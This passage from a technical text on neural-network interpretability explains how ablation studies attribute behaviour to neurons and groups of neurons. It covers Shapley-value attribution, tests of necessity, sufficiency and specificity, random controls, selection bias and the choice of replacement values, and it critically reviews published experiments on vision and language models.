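Two shortcuts made this feasible. Removing about 10 percent of the filters at random broke the network, so they stopped each run once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted the remaining steps as zero. They also wanted only the top 100 filters, so they stopped sampling any filter that was clearly above or below the cut-off. In a smaller network, the second shortcut needed only 8.7 percent of the samples used in full sampling, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

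They then removed filters from the top of the ranking and tested the network on images that they had not used to produce it:

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | Chance level |
| 20 at random | No change |

Reducing accuracy to chance required removing about twice as many filters when they were ranked by gradients. For single classes such as zebras and dumbbells, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also reduced accuracy on the class more than removing those with the largest leave-one-out effects.

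This is good evidence that the network depended on a small set of filters and that the ranking identified such a set. It does not validate the individual shares, because the test removed the filters together. A unit can have a high share even if removing it alone has little effect. In the group of A, B and C, for example, A has a higher share than C, but removing A alone has no effect, while removing C alone causes a 2-point drop.

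Shares can also be negative, when removing a unit improves performance on average. Ghorbani and Zou used negative shares to improve a network that classified faces by gender and made many errors on black women's faces. They calculated shares from half of a balanced set of photographs, removed the filters with the most negative shares, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy on black women's faces rose from 54.7 to 81.9 percent, and overall accuracy on the set rose from 84.9 to 91.7 percent.

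### From lesion studies to modern networks

A separate line of work reached the Shapley value by studying lesions. In 2000, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution from a small set of lesions and used the estimates to predict the effect of removing several neurons at once. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) chose the contribution values that made those predictions as accurate as possible. In small networks that controlled simulated agents, this method predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than predictions based on single lesions. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) then defined the contributions as Shapley values and named the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA).

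Biologists can rarely perform every combination of lesions, so early applications filled the gaps with predictions. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed laser ablations of eight pairs of sensory neurons in *C. elegans*. The score measured how reliably the worm moved towards each of four attractive chemicals. The experiments covered 31 of the 256 combinations, and a regression model predicted the scores for the rest. The ASE pair had the largest share for all four chemicals. The ASH pair had a negative share, which fits other evidence that it helps the worm avoid toxins.

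The regression explained only 65 to 80 percent of the variation in held-out experiments, so these shares are partly artifacts of the model. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* warns that such predictors can be biased when the lesions in the data depend on one another, as they often do in stroke patients.

Artificial networks avoid this problem because a researcher can ablate any combination of neurons directly. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* reports lesions of every neuron and connection in a small network, singly and in combinations, and argues that single lesions do not give a reliable causal picture even when they cover every element.

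Dixit and colleagues applied MSA to much larger systems. They began with digit classifiers that had 200 neurons in one hidden layer, and trained some of them with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They found that regularisation concentrated the task in a few neurons. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest shares reduced the regularised networks to chance, while the unregularised networks kept about 50 percent accuracy. Removing the other 160 neurons did not affect the regularised networks and slightly reduced the accuracy of the unregularised ones.

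They also analysed the language model Mixtral-8x7B, using as units its 256 "experts", each a complete feed-forward sub-network, with eight in every layer. The researchers sampled 1,000 orders and scored the model on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor. Experts in the early layers mattered for all the tasks, while later ones tended to matter for only one kind. One expert in an early layer stood out because removing it caused a 16 percent drop from an average accuracy of 87.8 percent, while removing the seven others in its layer made little difference.

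To test the ranking on harder problems, Dixit and colleagues used the shares from the arithmetic tasks to choose which experts to remove while the model solved school mathematics problems. The intact model's accuracy on these problems was about 65 percent. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest shares reduced accuracy by 14 percent, about as much as removing one expert with a high share. Removing the 40 experts with the highest shares reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers suggest that some of the 70 may have been redundant. They tested only the two ends of the ranking, though, and removing a random set of 70 would have shown how unusual it was to lose so little accuracy.

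MSA can also divide credit for an output with many parts. In a network that generates faces, Dixit and colleagues calculated how much each of 1,987 filters contributed to every pixel, then grouped the filters by where they contributed. When they removed a group that contributed to teeth, the network generated smiles with closed lips.

### What the shares leave out

*Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* presents MSA as a way to condense up to 2ⁿ measurements into one number per element. The condensing loses information. Like the steps of a single ablation curve, the shares sum to the total damage in any network, so that sum is not evidence of additivity. The same shares can also come from opposite arrangements, as in the four groups of six neurons from the discussion of ablation curves:

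| Arrangement | Leave-one-out effect | Last-removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal additive shares | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Full backups | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Jointly required | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The neurons in each group are interchangeable, so the Shapley value must assign each one a sixth of the damage. This is an advantage in the majority vote, because it shows that each voter matters, which the other two tests miss. But we cannot tell from the shares alone which of the four arrangements we have.

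The same ambiguity affects an "index of distributed computation" that Dixit and colleagues calculate from the shares. They square each share, divide by the sum of the squares to get a proportion pᵢ, and measure how evenly the proportions are spread:

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

D is 0 if one neuron has the whole effect and 1 if all the shares are equal. It was higher without regularisation, and higher for the digit 9 than for the simpler digit 1. All four arrangements in the table score 1, including six copies of a single neuron. D measures how evenly credit is spread, so a high value does not by itself show that the neurons compute something together.

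A small share can also be misleading, because each extra backup reduces it. If A is the only neuron that can supply 6 points, its share is 6. With one backup its share falls to 3, and with 99 it falls to 0.06, even though A itself has not changed.

The average also includes networks that never occur in normal use. Every position in the order has equal weight, so roughly half of the average comes from networks that have already lost at least half the group. For neuron 0 in the Llama model, 97 percent of the share comes from the case in which the other three neurons are all off. In Inception-v3, the network has already stopped working before a typical filter is removed in about 90 percent of random orders. The filter's share therefore comes almost entirely from the remaining orders, in which up to about 1,700 other filters are already missing. The average is useful for studying how a network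 withstands damage, but it is a poor guide to what a filter does in the intact network.

Some of the lost information can be recovered by reporting interactions beside the shares. Kaufman and colleagues did this for five yeast genes involved in repairing DNA, using 21 of the 32 possible combinations and predicting the others. The score was how well the yeast survived ultraviolet light, compared with yeast that had all five genes. Keeping only the largest terms gave a compact formula for it, where each gene is 1 if present and 0 if deleted:

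survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

Dividing each term equally among its genes gives RAD18 a share of about 0.43 and REV3 about 0.25. RAD18's share is somewhat less than twice REV3's, but the formula shows that RAD18 is essential for survival and REV3 is not, since survival falls to 0 without RAD18 but only to 0.39 without REV3. Kaufman and colleagues inferred that the yeast probably has another enzyme that can do the work of the one REV3 encodes.

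For larger groups, they define the interaction of each pair of elements as the Shapley value of the two treated as a single unit, minus the Shapley value of each one calculated with the other always off. They measure performance rather than damage, so backups have a negative interaction. If four neurons are full backups for one another and removing all four does 1 point of damage, each neuron's share is 0.25 and each pair's interaction is 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four neurons are required instead, the shares are still 0.25, but neither member of a pair can contribute without the other, so the interaction is 1/3 − 0 − 0 = +1/3. The interaction between neurons 0 and 1 in the Llama model is −3.72, compared with −3.80 for a pair among four full backups with the same total damage.

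## When a group effect shows joint responsibility

Shapley values divide the damage from ablation among the members of a group that the researcher has already chosen. They don't show whether ablating other groups of the same size would cause as much damage, whether this group alone could produce the behaviour, or whether ablating it would also impair unrelated behaviours. Answering these questions requires further tests and several controls.

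### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers test a group for three properties:

- Group necessity: ablating the whole group substantially changes the behaviour, so d(G) is large.
- Group sufficiency: the behaviour survives when the researcher keeps the group and ablates the other neurons in a stated part of the network, such as one layer.
- Specificity: ablating the group damages this behaviour much more than it damages others.

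None of these implies another. Suppose the stated part of the network contains only three neurons, A, B and C, each with an activation of 1. A and B form the group, and C lies outside it. The table gives the damage for four ways of scoring a task. In the third row, a second task has the same formula as the first. In the other rows, the second task doesn't depend on A or B.

| Score on the task | Damage without A and B | Damage with only A and B | Damage to the second task without A and B | The group is |
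|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(A + B + C − 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Necessary and specific |
| min(1, A + B + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sufficient |
| min(1, A + B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Necessary and sufficient |
| 0.05A + 0.05B + 0.9C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | Specific |

In the first row, the task also needs C, so keeping A and B is not enough. In the second, C is a backup for the whole group. In the last, the group affects only one task, and only slightly.

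Real groups can also pass one test and fail another. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), researchers selected neurons in the language model BERT that help distinguish AI-written text from human writing. The neurons passed a sufficiency test. But for five of the six AI text generators, ablating the neurons reduced accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0 to 0.06 for random groups of the same size. For the sixth generator, Cohere, accuracy fell by 1.06 points. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds, because mean ablation can put a network into states it never normally reaches. When they injected activations from other texts into the selected neurons, predictions on human writing flipped 10 to 16 times as often as with random neurons.

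Necessity can also stay the same while specificity changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), neuron circuits found by one method had an average necessity score of 0.49 under both zero and mean ablation, but their specificity gap was 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 points under mean ablation.

### Necessary groups and necessary members

When neurons are full backups for one another, the group is necessary but no single neuron is, whereas in a jointly required group every neuron is also necessary.

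A group of neurons can be necessary for a behaviour even if some of its neurons contribute nothing to it. If the behaviour depends on neuron A, any group that includes A will usually pass the necessity test. The sufficiency test has the same weakness, because adding neurons to a sufficient group usually leaves it sufficient. A large enough group can therefore pass both tests even if most of its neurons contribute nothing.

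A group of neurons is jointly responsible for an effect only if no single member accounts for it and ablating each member changes the damage in at least one combination with the others. The size of the group's effect is not enough to show this, but ablating subsets of the group can establish both conditions.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group to find how much of the group was necessary. The questions took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with the ones they have when the model answers only the first step. This is not strictly ablation, because the new values carry a signal of their own.

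The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the right one in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Doing the same to 12 random neurons from the same layers never had this effect. But changing the answer rarely required the whole group. Four, seven or eight neurons were enough on the *Lion King* question, depending on the model, and a single neuron was enough on some questions.

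In 17 of the 28 cases, the group also contained two non-overlapping sets of neurons, and changing either set alone changed the answer. Yavuz correctly concludes that such a group is not a single indispensable unit, but the two sets need not be backups for each other. If they were, the answer would stay right when only one set was changed.

Additive effects can produce the same pattern. Suppose that altering any one of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 0.5 logits. If the lead is 1.8 logits, altering any four neurons is enough to change the answer, and the group divides into three separate sets of four. If the lead is 4.8, changing it takes ten neurons, and any two sets of ten overlap.

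The results fit this explanation fairly well. The effects within the groups were roughly additive. Separate sets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

### Discovering groups in Llama-3.1-8B

Yavuz began with particular questions and looked for neurons that affected the answers. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons first and then worked out what they do. They call the groups communities, and found them in three steps:

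1. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. On each prompt, they estimated every feed-forward neuron's influence on the model's top prediction by multiplying its activation by a gradient, and kept the five most influential neurons in each layer.
2. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. If two unrelated neurons each appeared on 1 percent of prompts, for example, they would appear together on about 0.01 percent, or 1,000 prompts in ten million.
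3. A clustering algorithm divided the linked neurons into groups of up to 128. The researchers repeated this at six levels of detail and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than 20 percent of prompts.

Shilov and colleagues then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. Each test set neurons to zero at the last position in the prompt, in some or all of the layers that the group spans, and measured the KL divergence from the intact prediction. To pass on a prompt, a group had to meet all three conditions in the same set of layers:

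| Test | Feed-forward neurons ablated in those layers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | KL of at least 0.7 |
| Group sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | KL of at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | KL of at least 0.7 |

The second test is meaningful only alongside the third, because if the chosen layers hardly affect a prediction, ablating almost everything in them does no harm and any group would appear sufficient. The thresholds also allow the prediction to change somewhat. In the earlier "Paris" example, the right answer's probability fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and the KL divergence was 0.24, only slightly more than the sufficiency test allows.

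On 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure was 8.7 percent for groups that passed in four or more layers at once, and 3.3 percent for twelve or more. A group that passes accounts for what the layers where it passes contribute, not for the whole prediction, because attention and all the other feed-forward layers keep working. The share of predictions that depend on small groups could be higher than 10.3 percent, because the search could miss a group, for example if there are too few relevant prompts or if the neurons act at earlier positions in the text.

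As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, so that every group kept its size and layers and every neuron appeared equally often. In a smaller experiment with about a million prompts, the real groups covered 9.94 percent of prompts and the shuffled groups covered 2.91 percent.

The grouping clearly matters, but shuffled groups still achieved nearly 30% of the real groups' coverage. One reason may be that the shuffled neurons all came from groups that had passed on at least one prompt, so a single influential neuron could have been enough to make its new group pass. There were also many chances to cover each prompt, because it counted as covered if any group passed in any tested set of layers. Passing on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a group's members belong together, but passing on thousands of prompts of the same kind is much stronger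 evidence.

### Six neurons after "an"

One group met that standard, passing all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 percent of which ended in the article "an". The word after "an" must begin with a vowel sound, and the group promotes such words. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential". Without the group, its top prediction is "crucial", which cannot follow "an".

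These prompts had all passed the tests, so they could not show how often the group matters after "an" in general. The researchers therefore sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group passed on them. They tested six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14:

| Ablated in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All feed-forward neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
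| All feed-forward neurons except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

Ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The six selected neurons are therefore necessary on most of these prompts. Together with the four always-on neurons, they are also sufficient to replace the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the six layers. Removing only the six selected neurons did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in those layers, possibly because the remaining neurons then make unsuitable words more likely.

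To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts. They ran these tests with every other feed-forward neuron in the six layers ablated, apart from the always-on ones. The table identifies each neuron by its layer:

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
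| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 14, the strongest of the six, reduces the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 by itself, which is 86 percent of the reduction all six achieve together. Yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference, because neurons 5 and 12 can produce most of the same effect. Which neurons remain also matters more than how many, since neurons 5 and 12 preserve the prediction better than neurons 2, 8, 12 and 13 do.

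Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, with unequal votes. The group meets most of the requirements for joint responsibility. No single neuron is necessary in these tests, but removing several at once does great damage. Neurons 2, 8 and 13 have a combined effect even when the other three are off. The evidence for each individual neuron is less complete. Of the five other neurons, four bring the KL divergence below 0.5 when added individually to neuron 14, but one does not.

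All 100 prompts were ones on which the group had passed the tests, so keeping all six neurons had to work well and keeping none had to work badly. This selection did not guarantee what would happen when only some of the six were kept. The results also do not give the six neurons' ordinary leave-one-out effects, because in the intact network, other neurons in the same layers might compensate for a missing one or interfere with the rest.

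The group that copies names from earlier in the text passes the same three tests, but it stops working when it loses one particular neuron of its seven. That neuron is necessary under these conditions, and its loss is enough to explain the large effect of removing the whole group. A researcher can test whether the other six contribute by removing them and keeping this one.

### How much damage do random groups do?

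The damage from ablating a group of neurons is hard to interpret without ablating a matched random group in the same way for comparison. The matched group has the same number of neurons, chosen at random from the same layers.

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, the control did little. The researchers disabled the 5,228 grammar neurons in Llama-3-8B, then the same number of random neurons in each layer. They recorded how often the predicted next word changed its grammatical category:

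| Original category | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The number of neurons removed cannot explain such a large difference. But random neurons are a weak control here, because the researchers had chosen the grammar neurons partly for their strong influence on predictions. They first found 6,623 influential neurons, then used a statistical test to discard the 1,395 that did not favour particular grammatical categories. Since the discarded neurons were also influential, ablating some of them would have better tested whether the selected neurons matter especially for grammar.

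The measure also counts changes that aren't errors. For example, the adjective "new" and the noun "car" are both grammatical after "She bought a". The experiment therefore shows that the model's predictions depend on the selected neurons, but it doesn't show that the model's grammar gets worse without them.

Ablating random groups did much more damage in a study of models that write code. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) looked for neurons specific to five programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their "neurons" include units in both attention and feed-forward layers. They scored each unit by its activation and gradient, and counted it as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. Then they set the units to zero and measured the share of programming problems the model solved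 in three attempts.

The next table gives the percentage by which this share fell, recalculated from the raw scores. The last row gives the average fall across the five languages for units that were active in all of them.

| Language | Units ablated in Llama | Selected | Random | Units ablated in Qwen | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 86% | 35% | 1,931 | 49% | 8% |
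| Java | 1,008 | 44% | −4% | 1,809 | 48% | 6% |
| Python | 4,656 | 83% | 18% | 9,400 | 43% | 29% |
| Go | 315 | 88% | 5% | 6,110 | 94% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 43% | 1% | 1,463 | 19% | 4% |
| All five | 12,087 | 100% | 67% | 27,086 | 100% | 62% |

Removing the selected groups did more damage than removing random ones in every row, but the margin varies greatly. The Go result in Llama is the clearest. Removing 315 selected units, about 0.02 percent of the total, reduced the share of solved problems from 34.76 to 4.27 percent, while removing 315 random units reduced it only to 32.93 percent. For Python in Qwen, removing the selected units reduced the share from 76.83 to 43.90 percent, but removing random ones still reduced it to 54.88 percent.

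The control makes it hard to accept Yin and colleagues' claim that the zeros in the last row confirm these units' foundational role in encoding universal programming constructs. Removing the same number of random units, less than 1 percent of either model, eliminated around two-thirds of each model's ability to solve the problems. The selected units do matter more than random ones, but the models may have failed because they could no longer produce any coherent text, as in the general collapse described earlier.

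As with random ablation curves, a reliable comparison needs more than one random group. The number of random groups also limits how strong the evidence can be. If a selected group is no different from 20 random ones, it still has a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8 percent, of doing the most damage. Across 16 such tests, one false positive would be unsurprising.

*Calibrated concept profiles* compared each of 16 selected groups with 320 random groups. By chance, a selected group would do more damage than all 320 only once in 321 times (0.31 percent), which is just low enough to pass the usual 5 percent threshold after correcting for 16 tests. Eight of the selected groups passed at the end of training, compared with two early in training.

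### Choosing and testing on different prompts

Even a good random control can't correct for choosing and testing a group on the same prompts. Suppose that none of 10,000 neurons affects a behaviour, but their measured effects vary by chance around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the ten neurons with the largest measured effects will average about 3.4. This is far above the average for randomly chosen neurons on the same prompts, but it will fall to about 0 when the ten are tested on new prompts.

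Researchers can avoid this selection bias by fixing the group before testing it on held-out prompts. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B using ten questions about capital cities. Ablating them reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent on those questions and by 24 percent on ten new ones, so selection bias can explain little of the effect. Ablating random neurons changed the lead on the new questions by about 1 percent.

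But the neurons' activations hardly varied between questions, so ablating them removed almost the same signal each time. A group's effect can therefore carry over to new questions even if the group is unrelated to what any particular question asks.

Keeping prompts separate also means not choosing the search settings on the test prompts. Shilov and colleagues first chose their six levels of detail by comparing coverage on the test prompts. They then repeated the choice using only the discovery prompts and got the same six, with coverage of 10.21 percent on the discovery prompts and 10.28 percent on the test prompts.

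The separation between selection and test data is less clear in the grammar experiment. Its dataset contained only 300 adverb examples, and the researchers used half of them to find the neurons. The ablation test used 200 adverb examples, so they must have either collected more or reused some from the selection half. Reuse probably can't explain the gap between selected and random neurons, but it could have made the percentages too high.

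### Does the damage extend to unrelated tasks?

Testing specificity requires measuring the damage to other tasks as well. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han and colleagues measured it across 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

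For each task, they selected the top 0.1 percent of feed-forward neurons by estimated effect (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They then ablated these neurons while the model performed each of the other 45 tasks, so they never tested neurons on the task used to select them. Neurons selected for a different domain were also a stricter control than random neurons, because they mattered for some other task.

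On average, ablation reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. To check that this difference was not a coincidence, Han and colleagues randomly reassigned the tasks to domains 10,000 times and recalculated it. The *p* column gives the proportion of reassignments with a difference at least as large as the real one:

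| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Damage to other tasks in the domain | Damage to tasks in other domains | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | Below 0.0001 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 0.021 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 0.074 |

The evidence is strong for language and formal reasoning but weaker for social reasoning, where the difference could be due to chance. The overall average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counts equally, the average within-domain damage is 19.1 points.

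Specificity also depends on the size of the group. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05 percent of neurons did 15 points of damage within a domain and 1.2 points outside it, a ratio of about 13. Ablating the top 5 percent did 43 points of damage within the domain and 16.6 outside it, a ratio of 2.6. A larger group therefore looks more necessary but less specific. Damage was greater within the domain than outside it at all four sizes tested, so this finding does not depend on one cut-off.

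These results show that the models use partly separate neurons for different kinds of task, but not whether the neurons in each set are jointly responsible for anything, because Han and colleagues did not test subsets. Removing just a few of the neurons might cause most of the damage. Some of the damage could also come from a shared prompt template, which seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use.

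In the code study, removing Qwen's 9,400 Python units reduced the share of solved C++ problems by 5 percent, Go by 4 percent and JavaScript by 1 percent. Removing random groups of the same size reduced these by 19, 27 and 16 percent. This suggests that the selected units were more specific to Python than the random groups, even though removing random groups also considerably damaged Python performance. In Llama, however, the Python units were not specific to Python, since removing them reduced JavaScript performance by 78 percent, almost as much as Python performance.

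### How certain is the average?

The number of prompts determines how precisely a researcher can measure a group's effect. Researchers often express the uncertainty as a bootstrap interval. They draw a new sample of the same size from the tested prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculate the effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

Yavuz calculated such intervals over questions. For the capital-city neurons, the interval around the 27 percent reduction was 26 to 30 percent, so ten questions were enough. Results for the two-step questions were much less consistent. In one test on Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from a different question reduced the right answer's lead by 85 percent, with an interval of 2 to 140 percent. The true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to more than enough to change the answer.

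The width of the interval also depends on what the researcher resamples. Ten rephrasings of one question are likely to give similar results, so treating them as ten independent questions makes the interval too narrow. Yavuz resampled whole questions for the main results, but the intervals for the tests on rephrasings did not adjust for prompts that shared a question, so they may overstate the precision.

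### Which conclusion does each result support?

The last row of the table combines the requirements for joint responsibility. Each of the others supports a narrower claim.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it supports | Conclusion it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the group does much more damage than removing matched random groups | The behaviour depends on at least one member | Every member matters |
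| Removing any one member does little, but removing the group does great damage | The damage depends on losing several members together | All the members take part, or they all have the same function |
| Removing one member does almost as much damage as removing the group | That neuron is necessary | The other members contribute |
| Removing any one member does most of the damage | The members are jointly required | The group is sufficient |
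| The behaviour survives with only the group working in certain layers | The group is sufficient in those layers | The intact network needs the group |
| Altering either of two separate parts of the group changes the answer | Changing the answer does not require the whole group | The two parts are backups for each other |
| Selected and random groups both do heavy damage | The model is sensitive to losing that many neurons | The selected neurons account for all the damage |
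| Removing the group damages one task far more than others | The effect is specific among the tasks tested | The members work together |
| The group has a large effect on the prompts used to select it | The group is worth testing on new prompts | The effect will be as large on new prompts |
| On held-out prompts, the group beats many matched random groups, no single member accounts for its effect, and every member changes the damage in some combination | The members are jointly responsible for the behaviour under the tested conditions | The group represents something |

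## How the replacement value and the network's response change the result

Ablating a neuron replaces its signal with another value, and later layers respond to that value as if the neuron had produced it. The choice of value and the later layers' response can each raise or lower the measured damage, and so can change whether a group of neurons looks jointly responsible for a behaviour.

### Five replacement values

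| Ablation | Value inserted | Question it answers | How it can add damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the neuron has no output? | 0 may be far from the neuron's usual activations |
| Mean | The neuron's average activation over a set of prompts | What happens if the neuron no longer distinguishes between these prompts? | The neuron may never take its average value |
| Resampled | Its activation on another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if the neuron responds to the wrong prompt? | The value can conflict with what other neurons signal |
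| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched prompt that differs in one relevant detail | Does the behaviour depend on how the neuron signals this detail? | The value can point to a wrong answer |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average | How well could the model do without what this neuron signals about each prompt? | There may be no neutral constant |

The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean. If every prompt ends in "an", a neuron that responds to "an" has a high average activation, and inserting this average leaves most of its signal in place. Zero ablation, which Igor Shilov and colleagues used on their six "an" neurons, avoids this problem.

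Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablation causes damage. Deletion removes the information the neuron carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or create a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Ablation studies usually aim to measure deletion, but d(S) includes both effects.

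### A neuron that rests at 10

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is yes for half of them. One neuron's activation, a, is 11 when the answer is yes and 9 when it is no. The right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by 2 + 3(a − 10) on yes questions and by 2 − 3(a − 10) on no questions. With the neuron intact, this lead is 5 logits on both kinds of question, of which the neuron supplies 3 and other neurons supply 2.

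| Ablation | Value inserted | Lead on yes questions | Lead on no questions | Accuracy | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −28 | 32 | 50% | 13.99 |
| Mean | 10 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.12 |
| Resampled | 9 or 11 | −1 or 5 | 5 or −1 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual | 9 on yes questions, 11 on no questions | −1 | −1 | 0% | 1.31 |
| Optimal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.12 |

Mean ablation removes only the neuron's signal, and the model still answers every question correctly. Zero ablation has the same effect as overwhelming evidence for "no", so the model gets every yes question wrong. The average lead is 2 in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference.

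Counterfactual ablation reduces the lead by 6 points, twice the neuron's contribution, because it removes 3 points from the right answer and adds 3 to the wrong one. This makes the test sensitive, and may be why counterfactual values did the most damage in the study of modularity across 46 tasks. But the result doesn't measure what the model loses without the neuron.

The mean and the optimal constant are equal here only because yes and no questions are equally common. If four in five answers were yes, the mean would be 10.6, which would reduce the lead on no questions to 0.2. The optimal constant would be about 10.25, which would leave a lead of 1.3 on no questions and 2.7 on yes questions.

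The neuron also never has an activation of exactly 10. That does no harm here because the lead changes steadily between 9 and 11, but a later neuron with a sharper response could respond to 10 in an unusual way. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found neurons in the language model RoBERTa whose activations cluster around two values, neither of them zero. They suggested replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, a method they call peak ablation.

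### How much damage comes from the replacement?

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024 to minimize spoofing. They replace the neuron's activation with a constant, which they start at the neuron's mean and adjust by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the intact model's. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because a value drawn at random does the average damage of all the values it might take, which can't be less than the damage from the best constant.

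They tested attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small, on the task of predicting "Mary" or "John". The second column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each of the other methods, for the median component. The third shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the one from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
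|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 0.833 for its mean version, 1 for itself |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute all the excess over optimal ablation to spoofing. By this reasoning, about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value. The low correlation also means zero ablation changes which components look most important. These figures may overstate the problem for single neurons, because a head or a layer outputs many numbers and zero can be unnatural for any of them.

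Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. A researcher has to fit the constants on some prompts and measure the damage on others, or the damage will look too small. The best constant for one neuron can also depend on which others are off, so testing every combination of four neurons takes 15 fits. Even the best constant may carry some false information.

Many researchers still use zero as the replacement value. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, which score a chatbot's responses according to human preferences, from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models. They trained some to favour helpful responses, some harmless ones and some both. They chose zero ablation because results varied much more between models with mean ablation.

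Consistency across models is a weak reason to prefer a method, because a method that disrupts every model in the same way is also consistent. Tanwar and Atanasova selected the neurons with the highest average activations, which zero ablation moves furthest from their usual values. After ablation, high scores fell and low scores rose in the models trained for harmlessness. Accuracy at preferring refusals of offensive requests fell from 99 to 72 percent, while accuracy at preferring answers to safe questions that sound dangerous rose from 6 to 33 percent. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. A general loss of information would also push both scores towards chance, so these results do not show which explanation is correct.

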